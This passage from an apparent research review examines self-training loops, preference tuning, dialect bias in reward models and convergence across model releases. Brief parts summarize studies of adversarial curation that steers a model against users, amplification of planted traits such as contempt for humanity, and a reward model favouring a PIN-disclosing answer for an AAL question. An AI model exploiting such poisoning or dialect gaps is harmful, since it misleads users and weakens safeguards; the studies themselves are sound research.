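in each round. At a beta of 4, this has exactly the same effect as decoding at a temperature of 0.8. At a beta of 1, the odds go from 9:1 to 81:1 and then to 6,561:1. Many self-rewarding systems instead ask the model for a written judgement, which need not follow probability so closely.

### Raters who disagree

All of these loops use a single reward for everyone. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, study a loop with two rewards. A share of the choices follows one reward and the rest follow the other, as if two groups of people were choosing. They prove that the loop can keep both groups' favourites indefinitely when there is a very large number of outputs to choose from. As the groups' tastes become more distinct, the share of outputs that are a group's favourites approaches that group's share of the choices.

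Suppose that 30% of choosers favour *couch* and 70% favour *sofa*, and that everyone picks their own word nine times in ten when offered one of each. *Couch* settles at 25% under the formula that Falahati and colleagues use, even if it starts at 10%. But if a single reward model were trained on pairs from the same people, *couch* would win only 34% of those pairs, so it would get a lower score than *sofa* and eventually disappear.

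However, *couch* survives in the two-reward loop only if the minority picks it consistently. If everyone picks their own word only 70% of the time, *couch* disappears there as well.

The number of outputs matters just as much. With two outputs, the next round's share depends only on how often *couch* wins overall, so a 30% minority loses its word even if its members choose it whenever they can. With four outputs, the same minority keeps *couch* at about 12%, and with very many outputs at 30%, because its members are more likely to find a *couch* to choose. Comparisons for preference tuning usually come in pairs, so the word's survival with more outputs offers little reassurance about that kind of data.

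Falahati and colleagues also assume that everything outside the two groups' favourites becomes less common in every round. This excludes a compromise, such as *settee*, that both groups like fairly well.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) use an equation of the same form for a different purpose. In their model, some of the choosers work for a rival company and deliberately keep outputs that ordinary users dislike. If these attackers' rewards are positively correlated with the users', the model still moves towards what users want. If the correlation is negative, the model is not guaranteed to do so, and Wei and Zhang show that adding real data is not a sufficient defence.

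The equation does not distinguish attackers from a minority with different tastes, so a company that filtered out unusual raters to protect its model could also remove the people who were keeping *couch* in use. Individual choices are also noisy. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) adds this noise to the loop and studies how mixing in a fixed reference distribution can stabilize the loop.

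### Preferences that follow the model

People may come to like the wording they read most often. Wei and colleagues add this possibility to the loop of sampling outputs, keeping the preferred ones and retraining. They describe each output by its features, such as tone or style, and users prefer some to others. After each round, users' preferences move partway towards the average features of the new model's output.

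Without human data, an output with a large enough initial advantage, both in the model and in users' preferences, takes over completely. Wei and colleagues call this winner lock-in. In their experiment on CIFAR-10, simulated users who initially preferred aeroplanes drove the share of aeroplanes from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the users initially preferred cats, cats took over. When 90% of each training batch came from real photographs, all ten classes stayed about equally common, whichever class the users initially preferred.

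In this model, a rare variant can lose ground even if users initially like both variants equally. Suppose users start out indifferent between *sofa* and *couch*, but adapt completely to a language model that writes *sofa* 90% of the time and *couch* 10%. If each word counts as a separate feature and users choose with moderate sharpness (a setting of 1 in the model), they will pick *sofa* 69% of the time. If users don't notice which word they are reading, the two answers have the same features and neither gains an advantage.

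Wei and colleagues prove that enough real data leads to a single outcome from any starting point, but their proof requires more than five sixths of the data to be real even when users' preferences are very weak. With the settings of the CIFAR-10 experiment, no more than one example in ten billion could be synthetic. The loop was stable with 10% synthetic data, so the theorem greatly overstates how much real data is needed, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge.

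The choice of real data can matter more than its amount. In another run, Wei and colleagues aimed to keep each of four classes at 8% of the output or more. When half of the data was real and spread evenly over the classes, all four ended below that level. When they chose real data that favoured the four classes, all four ended above 8%, although only a third of the data was real.

### Several models at once

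*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses two models that train on each other's output as well as their own. More selection by users brings a single model's output closer to what they want, but with two models it can have the opposite effect, because a change in the first model alters the second, whose output is then used to train the first. The proof requires enough real data and a loss function with a single smooth minimum. Large neural networks don't have such a loss function, but the paper's experiments also found that more selection did not always help.

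So even if users of one product reliably choose *couch*, the word may still disappear from that product if its next model also learns from a rival that never writes it. In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) study larger networks without selection and find that training on one another's output makes models more alike, even when each has its own source of human data.

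### Measurements from one round to the next

The experiments below, from several research groups, mostly show variety falling over repeated rounds of selection while accuracy rises or holds steady. None of them tracks two interchangeable words or constructions.

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) repeatedly trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on general knowledge, mathematics and programming. In each round, the latest model gave 50 answers to every question. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the correct answers, used DPO to favour correct answers over wrong ones, or alternated between the two methods. Accuracy generally improved for four or five rounds and then levelled off.

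Mistral-7B's answers became more alike in word sequences and in meaning, and its mathematical solutions used fewer distinct equations. This happened with all three methods, among both correct and incorrect answers. DPO preserved slightly more variety in meaning than fine-tuning did.

The decline among correct answers is hard to reconcile with the simplest theory. Every correct answer received the same reward, so Ferbach and colleagues' theorem predicts that the correct answers should keep their relative shares. The decoding settings may explain the decline. Wu and colleagues generated answers at a temperature of 0.75 and a top-p of 0.95. In a fine-tuning loop with those settings, a variant with a 10% share would fall to about 5% in the first round, and top-p would exclude it in the second. Training may also have reinforced whichever correct answers happened to be common.

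Another of their findings fits the theorem better. Most of the problems that later models newly solved were ones the first model could already solve given enough attempts. Selection had made good answers more likely without adding many new ones.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) reports a similar experiment that used Qwen-1.5-7B and school mathematics problems, and measured the chance that at least one of several answers was correct. This chance did not decline over the rounds when the researchers filtered the training data with the true answers. It did decline when a larger but fallible model did the filtering, because the smaller model settled on wrong answers that the larger one had accepted. However, the measure counts a problem as solved whether the correct answers are all different or all identical, so it would not detect the loss of a correct alternative.

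*DIVE* (2025) compares ordinary self-improvement with a method designed to preserve variety. The second method produced more varied answers in every round on six measures, and its lead grew over the rounds. The lead could have grown because the loss of variety compounded under ordinary self-improvement, or because the new method added variety.

*Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) reports the steepest decline. It used IPO, a relative of DPO, and counted how many of every 100 completions were unique. Between the second and fourth rounds, the count fell from 82 to 5, 85 to 33, 100 to 63 and 95 to 7 in four versions of the experiment. Accuracy rose slightly in the first two versions and fell in the others. The completions were actions in a procedure for absorbing new information, so the task may need only a small set of good ones.

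Such experiments are also short. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), an early demonstration of a model judging its own answers, reports only three rounds in a single setting. With a 52/48 preference and a beta of 0.1, three rounds would still leave *couch* at about 1% of the output.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) report the closest test of whether the starting point matters. They planted a trait, such as superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, in a model and then trained a series of models on their predecessors' answers. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait on a scale up to 100. In the DPO experiments, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model.

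The traits grew stronger across a wide range of settings when each round continued from the latest model, and in some runs they reached an extreme. When each round restarted from the original model, the traits grew only with both a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and that growth stopped after the second round. In both versions, the reference was the model that began the round, so the comparison closely matches the first two loops in the table of *couch* shares, except that even the restarted models learned from the latest model's answers.

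Supervised fine-tuning alone mostly preserved or weakened a trait and rarely amplified it. When models learned from whole documents rather than chat answers, only 12 of 270 runs amplified the trait. One chat model trained on its predecessors' answers became steadily more superstitious, but none of ten repetitions with new random seeds reproduced this.

As the traits grew under DPO, a measure of how many ways each answer could continue rose at first, and fell only in runs where the text became incoherent. A model can therefore shift strongly toward a trait while its output becomes less predictable.

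Roe and colleagues set the direction of selection themselves by always preferring the latest model's answers. Real users might stop rewarding a trait once it became annoying, but they would have less reason to tire of the word *sofa*.

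## Dialects and minority groups in the training loop

Few people would mind if a chatbot never wrote *couch*, but many variants show who is speaking. Dialect forms have some protection that *couch* lacks, because the surrounding text often predicts them. Current models use that cue only partly, and they still mostly choose standard forms when they continue a text in African American English. It is uncertain whether preference tuning makes this worse. Reward models consistently gave lower scores to dialect text produced by a program, but not to dialect text written by people. No published study seems to have followed a dialect feature through several preference-tuned generations.

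### Variation that depends on the speaker

The learners of *fip* and *tay* had no cue to which marker would come next. Dialect variation, by contrast, follows social patterns, and *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarizes fifty years of research on them. Linguists first linked competing forms to class, age and gender, then to local communities and networks. More recently they have studied how speakers choose forms to express something about themselves.

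Most research on dialect in language models concerns the English of many Black Americans. Researchers call it African American Language (AAL), African American English or African American Vernacular English, and compare it with White Mainstream English, also called Standard American English. AAL has its own grammatical rules, such as negative concord (*ain't nobody*) and the use of *be* for habitual actions (*he be working*).

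Suppose that 5% of a training corpus comes from writers of AAL, who use negative concord in 80% of the places where it could occur, and that nobody else uses it. Negative concord then has a 4% share across the whole corpus. If a model's predictions didn't depend on who was writing, it would give negative concord a 4% chance everywhere, and sampling with a top-p of 0.95 would exclude it. A model that adjusted its predictions to the writer would give it an 80% chance after a passage of AAL and almost none elsewhere. Sampling from that model at a temperature of 0.8 would raise the share of negative concord in AAL text to 85%, because it is already the majority form in that text.

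A self-training loop could still lose the form if the prompts that generate its training text contain little AAL. The model could continue an AAL passage but would rarely be given one, so its output would contain few AAL examples for training the next model. For dialects, the choice of prompts may matter more than the decoding settings.

### Do models follow the writer's dialect?

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports a test of six models with 14 to 70 billion weights. The researchers collected 17,479 tweets in African American Language (AAL) and had Google's Gemini rewrite them in mainstream English. They split each pair into an opening and a continuation, then asked each model which of the two continuations better fitted a given opening. The table shows how often each model chose the AAL continuation in a set of 2,000 pairs.

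| Model | After a mainstream opening | After an AAL opening |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 10.9% | 39.3% |
| Phi-3 | 20.3% | 32.6% |
| Mistral Small | 11.4% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 24.5% | 43.8% |
| Gemma-3 | 17.1% | 42.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.4% | 41.3% |

An AAL opening made every model more likely to choose AAL, but none chose it half the time. Figures for individual models are not very stable. In another run of the same test, Gemma-3 chose AAL 63.4% of the time after an AAL opening, and DeepSeek-R1 split its choices about evenly whatever the opening.

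All six models also assigned a higher probability to the mainstream continuation, even after an AAL opening, and the gap was widest for texts with constructions such as negative concord. Dialect may not explain the whole gap, because a language model wrote the mainstream versions, and other models tend to assign high probabilities to such text.

The models' internal activations contain information about the dialect of the text. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of nine models, and it identified the dialect of a question at least 99% of the time. In the six-model test, the researchers shifted the activations along a vector from mainstream English towards AAL. Without further training, the models then chose the AAL continuation 18 to 24 percentage points more often after an AAL opening. The models can therefore choose AAL continuations more often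 than they do by default.

All six models had gone through instruction tuning, and the researchers did not test the corresponding base models, so the results cannot show which stage of training produced the preference for mainstream forms.

### Scores for answers in dialect

Preference tuning could remove the protection that context provides if reward models gave AAL answers lower scores whatever the user had written. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models for this. They took 1,843 questions from RewardBench, a standard test that pairs each question with a better and a worse answer, and used a program to convert the texts into AAL. Ten of its rules changed grammar, and ten changed spelling to reflect pronunciation. They also used 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly AAL tweets with mainstream paraphrases.

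| Texts | Models that scored mainstream English higher | Models that scored AAL higher | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program's translations | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Human-written pairs | 6 | 9 | 2 |

With the program's translations, the average gap in favour of mainstream English ranged from 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations, depending on the model. If the gaps follow a bell curve and these are standard deviations of the gaps themselves, the mainstream version scored higher in roughly 67% to 85% of pairs.

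Neither set of texts is ideal. AAL-speaking linguistics students had earlier rated the output of the pronunciation rules high for preserving meaning (4.69 out of 5) but only moderate for naturalness (3.01), so some of the reward models' low scores may be due to awkward text rather than to AAL. The human-written pairs are natural but are not answers to questions, so the reward models had to score them after an empty prompt, unlike their training data.

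Mire and colleagues also used the program's translations to test whether the dialect of the question mattered. The models scored mainstream answers higher by 0.39 to 0.96 standard deviations after a mainstream question, and by 0.34 to 0.85 after an AAL question. A language model tuned on such scores would learn to avoid AAL even when the user writes in it. In the earlier example, negative concord had an 80% share after a passage of AAL. At a beta of 0.1, a preference of only 52% to 48% for the mainstream form would reduce that share to 64% in one round. If each tuned model became the next reference, the share would fall to about 7% after five rounds.

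Some users may want mainstream answers. Mire and colleagues cite work by Finch and colleagues in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL lower on qualities such as trustworthiness than one that used mainstream English. A chatbot's reply need not match the user's dialect, because it is not the user's own speech. But a model that continues or edits someone's text replaces their voice if it switches to mainstream forms.

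### A direction that changes with the topic

Yang tested ten other reward models and found that neither dialect consistently led to higher scores. Each model scored the correct answer to a reasoning problem twice, once with the problem in mainstream English and once in AAL. Five models scored the answer reliably higher after the mainstream version, three scored it reliably higher after the AAL version, and two showed no reliable difference. Averaged across the models, scores were higher after the mainstream version in programming and after the AAL version in logic and planning, with no reliable difference in mathematics. According to Yang, the direction changed by topic in every model. The effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. Two of the reward models started from the same 8-billion-weight Llama, one before instruction tuning and one after it, and their score differences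 went in opposite directions.

However, Yang varied the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same, whereas preference tuning compares different answers to one question. If a reward model adds the same bonus to every answer to an AAL question, the bonus cancels out in the formula for the optimum and would not make the tuned model write AAL any more or less often. So these results don't directly contradict the lower scores for AAL answers.

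In another test, Yang had the reward models score single tokens as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Tokens that appeared only in dialect texts, such as *wanna* and *lil*, scored higher on average than those that appeared only in mainstream texts, such as *Calculate* and *regardless*. For AAL, this was true of nine of the ten models. This result counts against the simplest explanation of a bias, that reward models lower the score for each dialect word. But *lil* and *regardless* are not variants of each other, and *lil* may just fit the question better.

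This evidence makes it hard to argue that reward steadily selects against dialect. The only consistent support comes from answers that a program translated, while human-written texts gave mixed results. If the direction of the preference varied randomly between reward models, the effects of successive rounds would partly cancel, as accidental preferences do when developers collect new votes for each round.

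If the direction depended reliably on the topic, tuning could make AAL more common in answers about planning and remove it from answers about programming, much as learners in the laboratory tied each plural marker to particular nouns. Counts over all topics might then hardly change, even though AAL speakers had lost their forms in half of their conversations.

### Misreading a dialect and not writing it

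A model can misread African American Language (AAL) even when its written AAL is fluent, and it can understand AAL without ever writing it. Only the failure to write AAL removes dialect forms from the text that later models learn from, but much of the evidence is about misreading.

When Mire and colleagues translated both questions and answers into AAL, all 17 reward models became less accurate at picking the better answer, by an average of four percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One reward model correctly favoured a refusal when the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but favoured an answer that gave out the number when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Such errors could make a tuned model less safe for AAL speakers, but they do not show whether it will write AAL.

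Recent language models also make more errors on AAL than on mainstream English. Yang tested eight of them on about 1,200 reasoning problems, each in mainstream English and in a version rewritten by AAL speakers. Every model did worse on the AAL versions, by 1.5 to 5.7 points, with or without step-by-step reasoning. With it, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 91.1% of the mainstream versions and 88.0% of the AAL versions. To test whether the gap came from how models split dialect words into tokens, Yang fed the problems to nine smaller models one character at a time. The gap widened in five and narrowed in four, so tokenization does not seem to explain it.

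Yang also examined gradients in nine base models. A gradient gives the direction in which training on a text would change a model's weights. The gradients for the same problem in mainstream English and in AAL had an average similarity of 0.35, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated mainstream problems. Randomly deleting 15% of a problem's characters had about the same effect as changing the dialect (0.36). The models also predicted AAL less well, giving a typical token in an AAL problem about 57% of the probability they gave one in the mainstream version.

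These were base models, so the disadvantage exists before any preference tuning. Yang concludes that dialect text is harder for models to learn from. But a model can learn to write *ain't nobody* only if AAL text changes it in ways that mainstream text doesn't, so identical gradients from the two kinds of text would be a bad sign for the survival of dialect forms. Yang did not train any models, so the measurements don't show how much AAL a model would retain.

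### Gaps between groups in a self-training loop

Researchers have studied social groups in training loops mostly in terms of fairness, meaning whether a model works equally well for different people. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) tracked how models' outputs alter their successors' training data over many generations, and reported that both performance and fairness declined.

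In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 27,752 biographies of people in 28 professions. The model then received the first 30 tokens of each biography and wrote the rest, and the results became the next round's training data. In one version of the loop, each round continued from the latest weights, and in another it restarted from the same earlier model. A control model kept training on the human biographies.

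To measure bias, the researchers asked each model to choose a person's profession from two options and compared its accuracy for men and women. The table gives the gap in percentage points, averaged over the professions so that large gaps count for more.

| Rounds after the first human training | Human text only | Model text, continuing | Model text, restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
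| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 17.4 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 14.2 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 18.3 |
| 5 | not tested | 19.4 | 17.9 |

The gap widened with model text but not with human text, so repeated training alone does not explain the widening. The gap widened even though people had written nearly half of the text in an average biography. Among nurses, the model was 9 points more accurate for women at the start and 43 points more accurate after five rounds in the continuing loop.

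The averages make the trend look more regular than it is. The gap for physicians was 29, 15, 5, 44 and 12 points in successive rounds. In another continuing loop, where the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the average gap peaked at 18.8 points in the second round and fell to 13.5 by the fifth. In that fifth round, the model scored no better than guessing on a general knowledge test.

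Proskurina and colleagues argue that unfairness appears before the usual signs of collapse. In the first round, the gap grew while general knowledge barely changed. They also point out that perplexity kept improving, but they measured it on each round's own training text, so the improvement mainly shows that the synthetic biographies became easier to predict. The later fall in general knowledge is not a clear sign of collapse either. After four further rounds, the score had dropped from 42.1% to 33.8% in the continuing loop, but training on human text alone lowered it almost as much, to 34.6%.

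The experiment shows that model-written text can widen a gap between two groups, but it involved no preference tuning, and the link between gender and profession is not a linguistic variant. A similar loop with biographies written in AAL and in mainstream English could test whether the same happens with dialects.

### Arguments about the long tail

Vanmassenhove (2025), in *Losing our Tail, Again*, argues that such loops will strip languages of their long tail, the many words and constructions that are each rare. In this view, people make a language more systematic as they pass it on, while the vocabulary of a thriving language keeps growing. Models instead favour what is already frequent, so a language that depends on them will become narrower.

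This is a position paper, but it cites an earlier machine translation experiment by Vanmassenhove and colleagues. The systems overused *président*, the masculine French word for "president", and under repeated training the feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared. Because *présidentes* specifies that the presidents are women, its loss removes a distinction in meaning as well as a choice between variants.

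The argument is weaker for forms whose frequency depends on who is speaking. Negative concord is rare in English as a whole but common in AAL, so a model that favours frequent forms could still keep it where AAL speakers use it. Pressure towards a standard is also not new. Vanmassenhove notes that the printing press strengthened dominant dialects too, and acknowledges that other researchers might see the flattening of language as useful standardization.

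Vanmassenhove also warns against comparing a single model's text with a single person's. A model trained on millions of writers can seem more varied than any one of them, but if it gives everyone similar text, it does not reproduce the differences between people.

*Position* (2026) argues that communities with little written text are at particular risk, because they may have to supplement it with synthetic data. It also warns that programs that detect synthetic text may be biased against uncommon language. If so, a filter meant to protect human writing could discard dialect.

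Zaghouani offers twelve guidelines for building dialect collections with the help of language models, and describes them as deliberately non-experimental. Zaghouani warns of "prestige drift", in which repeated processing gradually replaces dialect forms with those of a higher-status variety. Some of this can happen before a model is trained. A program that standardizes Arabic spelling may change the Gulf form *chinna* to *kinna*, which hides a difference in pronunciation. The original spelling can't be recovered from the standardized text, so it is lost unless the collection keeps both.

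### Measuring a dialect from one model to the next

*Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026) comes closest to measuring what one generation of synthetic text does to a dialect. It compares models that turn standard sentences into regional dialects by counting how many characters they change. A model trained on synthetic dialect made only 45% as much change as human dialect writers did, compared with 56% for a model trained on the original sentences. The gap between the models was wider for differences between regions, which were 31% as large as in human writing for the model trained on synthetic dialect and 76% as large for the other. The paper leaves open whether synthetic text distorts dialects in other ways, and the comparison doesn't include preference tuning or a second generation.

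Zaghouani's guidelines suggest how to extend such measurements. Speakers of a dialect would help choose a list of its typical words, spellings and constructions, and researchers would count these in each new version of a collection. The same method could work for a series of preference-tuned models if researchers counted the forms in responses to both dialect and neutral prompts. A fall only in responses to neutral prompts would mean the models used the dialect less by default, while a fall in responses to dialect prompts would mean they also used it less with its own speakers.

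## What passes between real model releases, and whether they grow more alike

Released language models learn from earlier ones. A new model can inherit from several older models at once, including those of rival developers, and it usually trains on a large amount of human text as well, so releases don't form a chain like the one that passed *fip* and *tay* from person to person. Since 2023 the answers of several model families have become more alike, while one family has recently moved the other way. The available comparisons can't separate the effect of inheritance from that of everything else that changes between releases.

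### Model text on the web

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that developers use to train language models. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or revised. Since January 2025 that share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 in the previous two years.

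Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, put the figure for English pages in July 2026 at only 10%. Both teams used a detector called Open Pangram, but Visokay and colleagues added a second detector and corrected for pages that the detectors missed or wrongly flagged, which may explain part of the gap. Bestvater and colleagues flagged more than a third of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Pew Research Center, which ran that study, cautions that only 10–15% of pages carry a date and that the dated pages are not a random sample. The share may be even higher for new articles. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports a count by the company Graphite in which human and AI articles had been roughly equal in number since November 2024.

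Model text is most common on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs. Visokay and colleagues found it on 27.5% of pages there, compared with 11.6% on the most central sites. A developer who favours well-connected sites will therefore collect less model text, but probably also less local and informal writing.

The effect on a single word could still be modest. Suppose people choose *couch* 10% of the time, and it is chosen 1% of the time on pages with model text. If the furniture comes up equally often on both kinds of page, *couch* would have a 7.8% share in the August 2026 crawl, compared with about 10% in a crawl from 2019.

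Bestvater and colleagues also counted the Oxford comma, the optional comma before *and* in a list such as *red, white, and blue*. It has a true competing variant, the same list without the comma, and language models use it more than people do. On pages published since ChatGPT's release, its frequency rose 63%, from 34 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 56 in early 2026. About two fifths of that rise came in the first six months. Models also tend to list things in threes, so the count could rise because pages contain more lists. To measure the preference for the comma, researchers would also have to count the lists without it.

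### Text from chosen teachers

Developers also generate training text on purpose, as the K2 Team did for pretraining. Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's output, uses far less text but affects the new model's answers more directly. Olmo 3 Think, for example, lost most of its variety when it learned from other models' reasoning.

Distillation also happens between companies in different countries. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against American ones. According to CyberScoop, their advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies say the campaigns involved billions of tokens across millions of exchanges. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese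 AI firms* adds that the agencies list which American model each company targeted.

Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. The Chinese Embassy in Washington denied similar accusations made in the spring, in a statement quoted by TechRadar, and said that Beijing takes intellectual property seriously. But Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that they describe increasingly sophisticated ways of training domestic models on American output.

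Billions of tokens are a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus, but they could still influence a model heavily if developers use them as examples of good answers, because those examples shape what the model writes by default.

The word *serendipity* illustrates how this might happen. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. When the request was to pick a word, 46% of the answers were *serendipity*. Parikh also tested the released checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B. The base model never gave that answer in 199 tries, but after supervised fine-tuning it did so 14% of the time. The word appears in 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, and in some of them a simulated random-word tool returns it more often than any other word. Those examples are a plausible source, but Parikh did not retrain the model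 without them. Later training reduced the rate to 2%, and two smaller models from similar pipelines never produced the word.

### Judgements, weights and shared reading

A model can also influence later models by judging text, which passes on its preferences but none of its wording. For example, GPT models chose between some of the answers in Olmo 3's preference data.

Jiang and colleagues tested how well such judgements match people's. They had 25 people rate each answer to open-ended requests, and compared the ratings with scores from language models and reward models. The scores matched people's ratings less well when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed. Two answers that differ only in *sofa* and *couch* are about as similar in quality as answers can be, so a model's judgement could easily introduce a preference that most people don't have.

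Models that inherit the same weights can still differ in how varied their answers are. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 both descend from the same base model. In Parikh's test, v3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while v3.2 did so in only seven. Their most common answers differed in 40 categories. The later training made v3.2 one of the three most unusual models in the test.

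Specific uncommon answers do seem to pass between related models, though. For 56 of 93 models, the model with the most similar uncommon answers came from the same family. Parikh expected only about 43, based on simulations that kept how unusual each answer was but redrew the words. The test can't show whether the resemblance came through weights or shared data.

Models can converge without any training, by reading the same text. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Web Dynamics*, gave three models from different countries a pool of 20 human posts about cryptocurrencies. At each step, every model read a random half of the pool and added a sentence about the future of Bitcoin. After 60 steps, the models had written 90% of the pool, and their sentences meant nearly the same thing. They might also have converged if people had written all the posts, because at each step they read a larger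 sample of the same pool.

### The human text that a new model sees again

A developer who trains a model from random weights needs a full training corpus, and the old human text is still available. Common Crawl holds more than 300 billion pages spanning 18 years, according to Axios. A model trained on those pages can learn *couch* from the same sentences its predecessors saw and from newer human writing.

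When developers continue training an existing model, they need not show it those sentences again. Unless they mix human text back in, the model has only what its weights retained from earlier training. A model trained on distilled answers receives human writing only in the teacher model's version.

Releases trained from scratch are therefore probably closer to the closed loops that accumulated data than to those that replaced it. But developers filter old text and change how much of each kind they use, and many do not publish the details. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) lists the data sources of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3, Mistral 7B v0.3 and GPT-4o as undisclosed. For models like these, nobody outside the company can work out how much of the original human text is reused.

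### How alike current models are

"Artificial Hivemind", by Jiang and colleagues, is the best-known evidence of convergence. In that study, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request usually exceeded 0.8, and answers from different models were not much less similar. DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max were one of the most similar pairs, at 0.82. Answers to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2 on the same scale. The 100 test requests came from a collection of 26,070 taken from real conversations with a chatbot, and the full study covered more than 70 models.

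For each request, Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 25 main models' 1,250 answers and picked out the 50 most alike, which came from about eight different models on average. Some answers shared whole phrases. When asked to advertise phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Changing the sampling method to encourage variety made little difference, as 61% of pairs from the same model still scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open but suggest shared data sources or contamination with synthetic text.

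Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will score as fairly similar. Using responses shared by Jiang and colleagues, they compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. Ordinary pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. They also did not find the two groups of metaphors that the original study described. About 90% of the answers used a river and only 3% used weaving, alongside many rarer ideas.

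Their other objection is that the original study has no human comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may reflect a human favourite. Parikh offers a rough comparison for 20 of the one-word categories, using older records of people's first answers. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. *Oak* accounted for 95% of the models' trees and 31% of people's. The people were US undergraduates in about 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could, so the tasks differed.

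The models' top answer was also the most frequent in general text in only 14 of the 96 categories. A bias towards common words, like the one that low-temperature decoding or typicality would produce, is therefore not enough to explain which answers the models favour. However, *oak* and *elm* name different trees, so even this exact count is little evidence about two names for the same thing.

### Newer releases compared with older ones

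*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) looked for a trend in 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 by comparing models from different providers that came out at around the same time. The average distance between answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 when models were asked for unusual uses for everyday objects, but only from about 0.34 to 0.32 on the hundred requests from the Hivemind study.

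The larger fall in distance may have occurred simply because newer models wrote longer lists. Each model's whole list of uses counted as a single answer, and longer lists are more likely to overlap. Patel and colleagues also note that they could not account for distillation or shared training data between providers, which a researcher studying inheritance would want to measure.

Parikh's scores follow individual families. A model's score is the average of

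−log₂(share of its answer among the other models' answers)

so each extra bit means that its answers are half as common elsewhere, and a fall means that the model has become more conventional.

| Family | Earlier release | Later release | Later still |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2.06 (GPT-3.5) | 1.24 (GPT-6.1 Sol) | |
| Gemini | 2.11 (2.5 Pro) | 1.13 (3.6 Flash) | |
| Grok | 1.82 (4.20) | 1.17 (4.5) | about the same |
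| Qwen | 1.98 (2.5-72B) | 1.20–1.57 (Qwen 3 releases) | |
| Claude | 2.29 (3 Haiku) | 1.00 (Opus 4.5) | 1.98 (Sonnet 5.5) |
| DeepSeek | 1.61 (v3-0324) | 3.23 (v3.2) | 1.81 (v4-pro) |

Claude's reversal is uneven, since Opus 5.5 scored only 1.35. Across all six families, newer models were somewhat more conventional. But some families mix large and small models, and when Parikh compared only models of the same tier, the overall trend was too weak to distinguish from chance. The decline remained within GPT, Grok, the Gemini Flash models and the largest Qwen models.

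Gude and colleagues had models from 2023 and newer ones write the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles, then analyzed the results with a detailed computer grammar of English. The newer models used a narrower range of sentence structures and a much narrower range of word types (classes of words that behave alike grammatically). Human journalists' writing hardly changed between 2023 and 2025.

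Contractions come closer to a test of minority variants, because *don't* and *do not* mean the same thing. *Beyond "AI Language"* (Rudnicka and Juzek, 2026) compares a 2024 set of essays by six models with a 2026 set that six mostly newer models wrote from the same prompts. In the essays on health misinformation, GPT-3.5 used about 120 contractions per million words. Claude Haiku used about 2,550 in the 2024 set, and its successor, Haiku 4.5, used more than 30,000. Another model in the 2026 set used about 1,200. A form that is rare in one release can therefore become much more common in the next, while a rival company's model still rarely uses it.

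Rudnicka and Juzek also compared how often each model used the most common words. Most of the newer models had moved towards a more direct style, using *because* and *but* more often. Individual models remained recognisable, so models from different developers can change in the same direction without writing identically.

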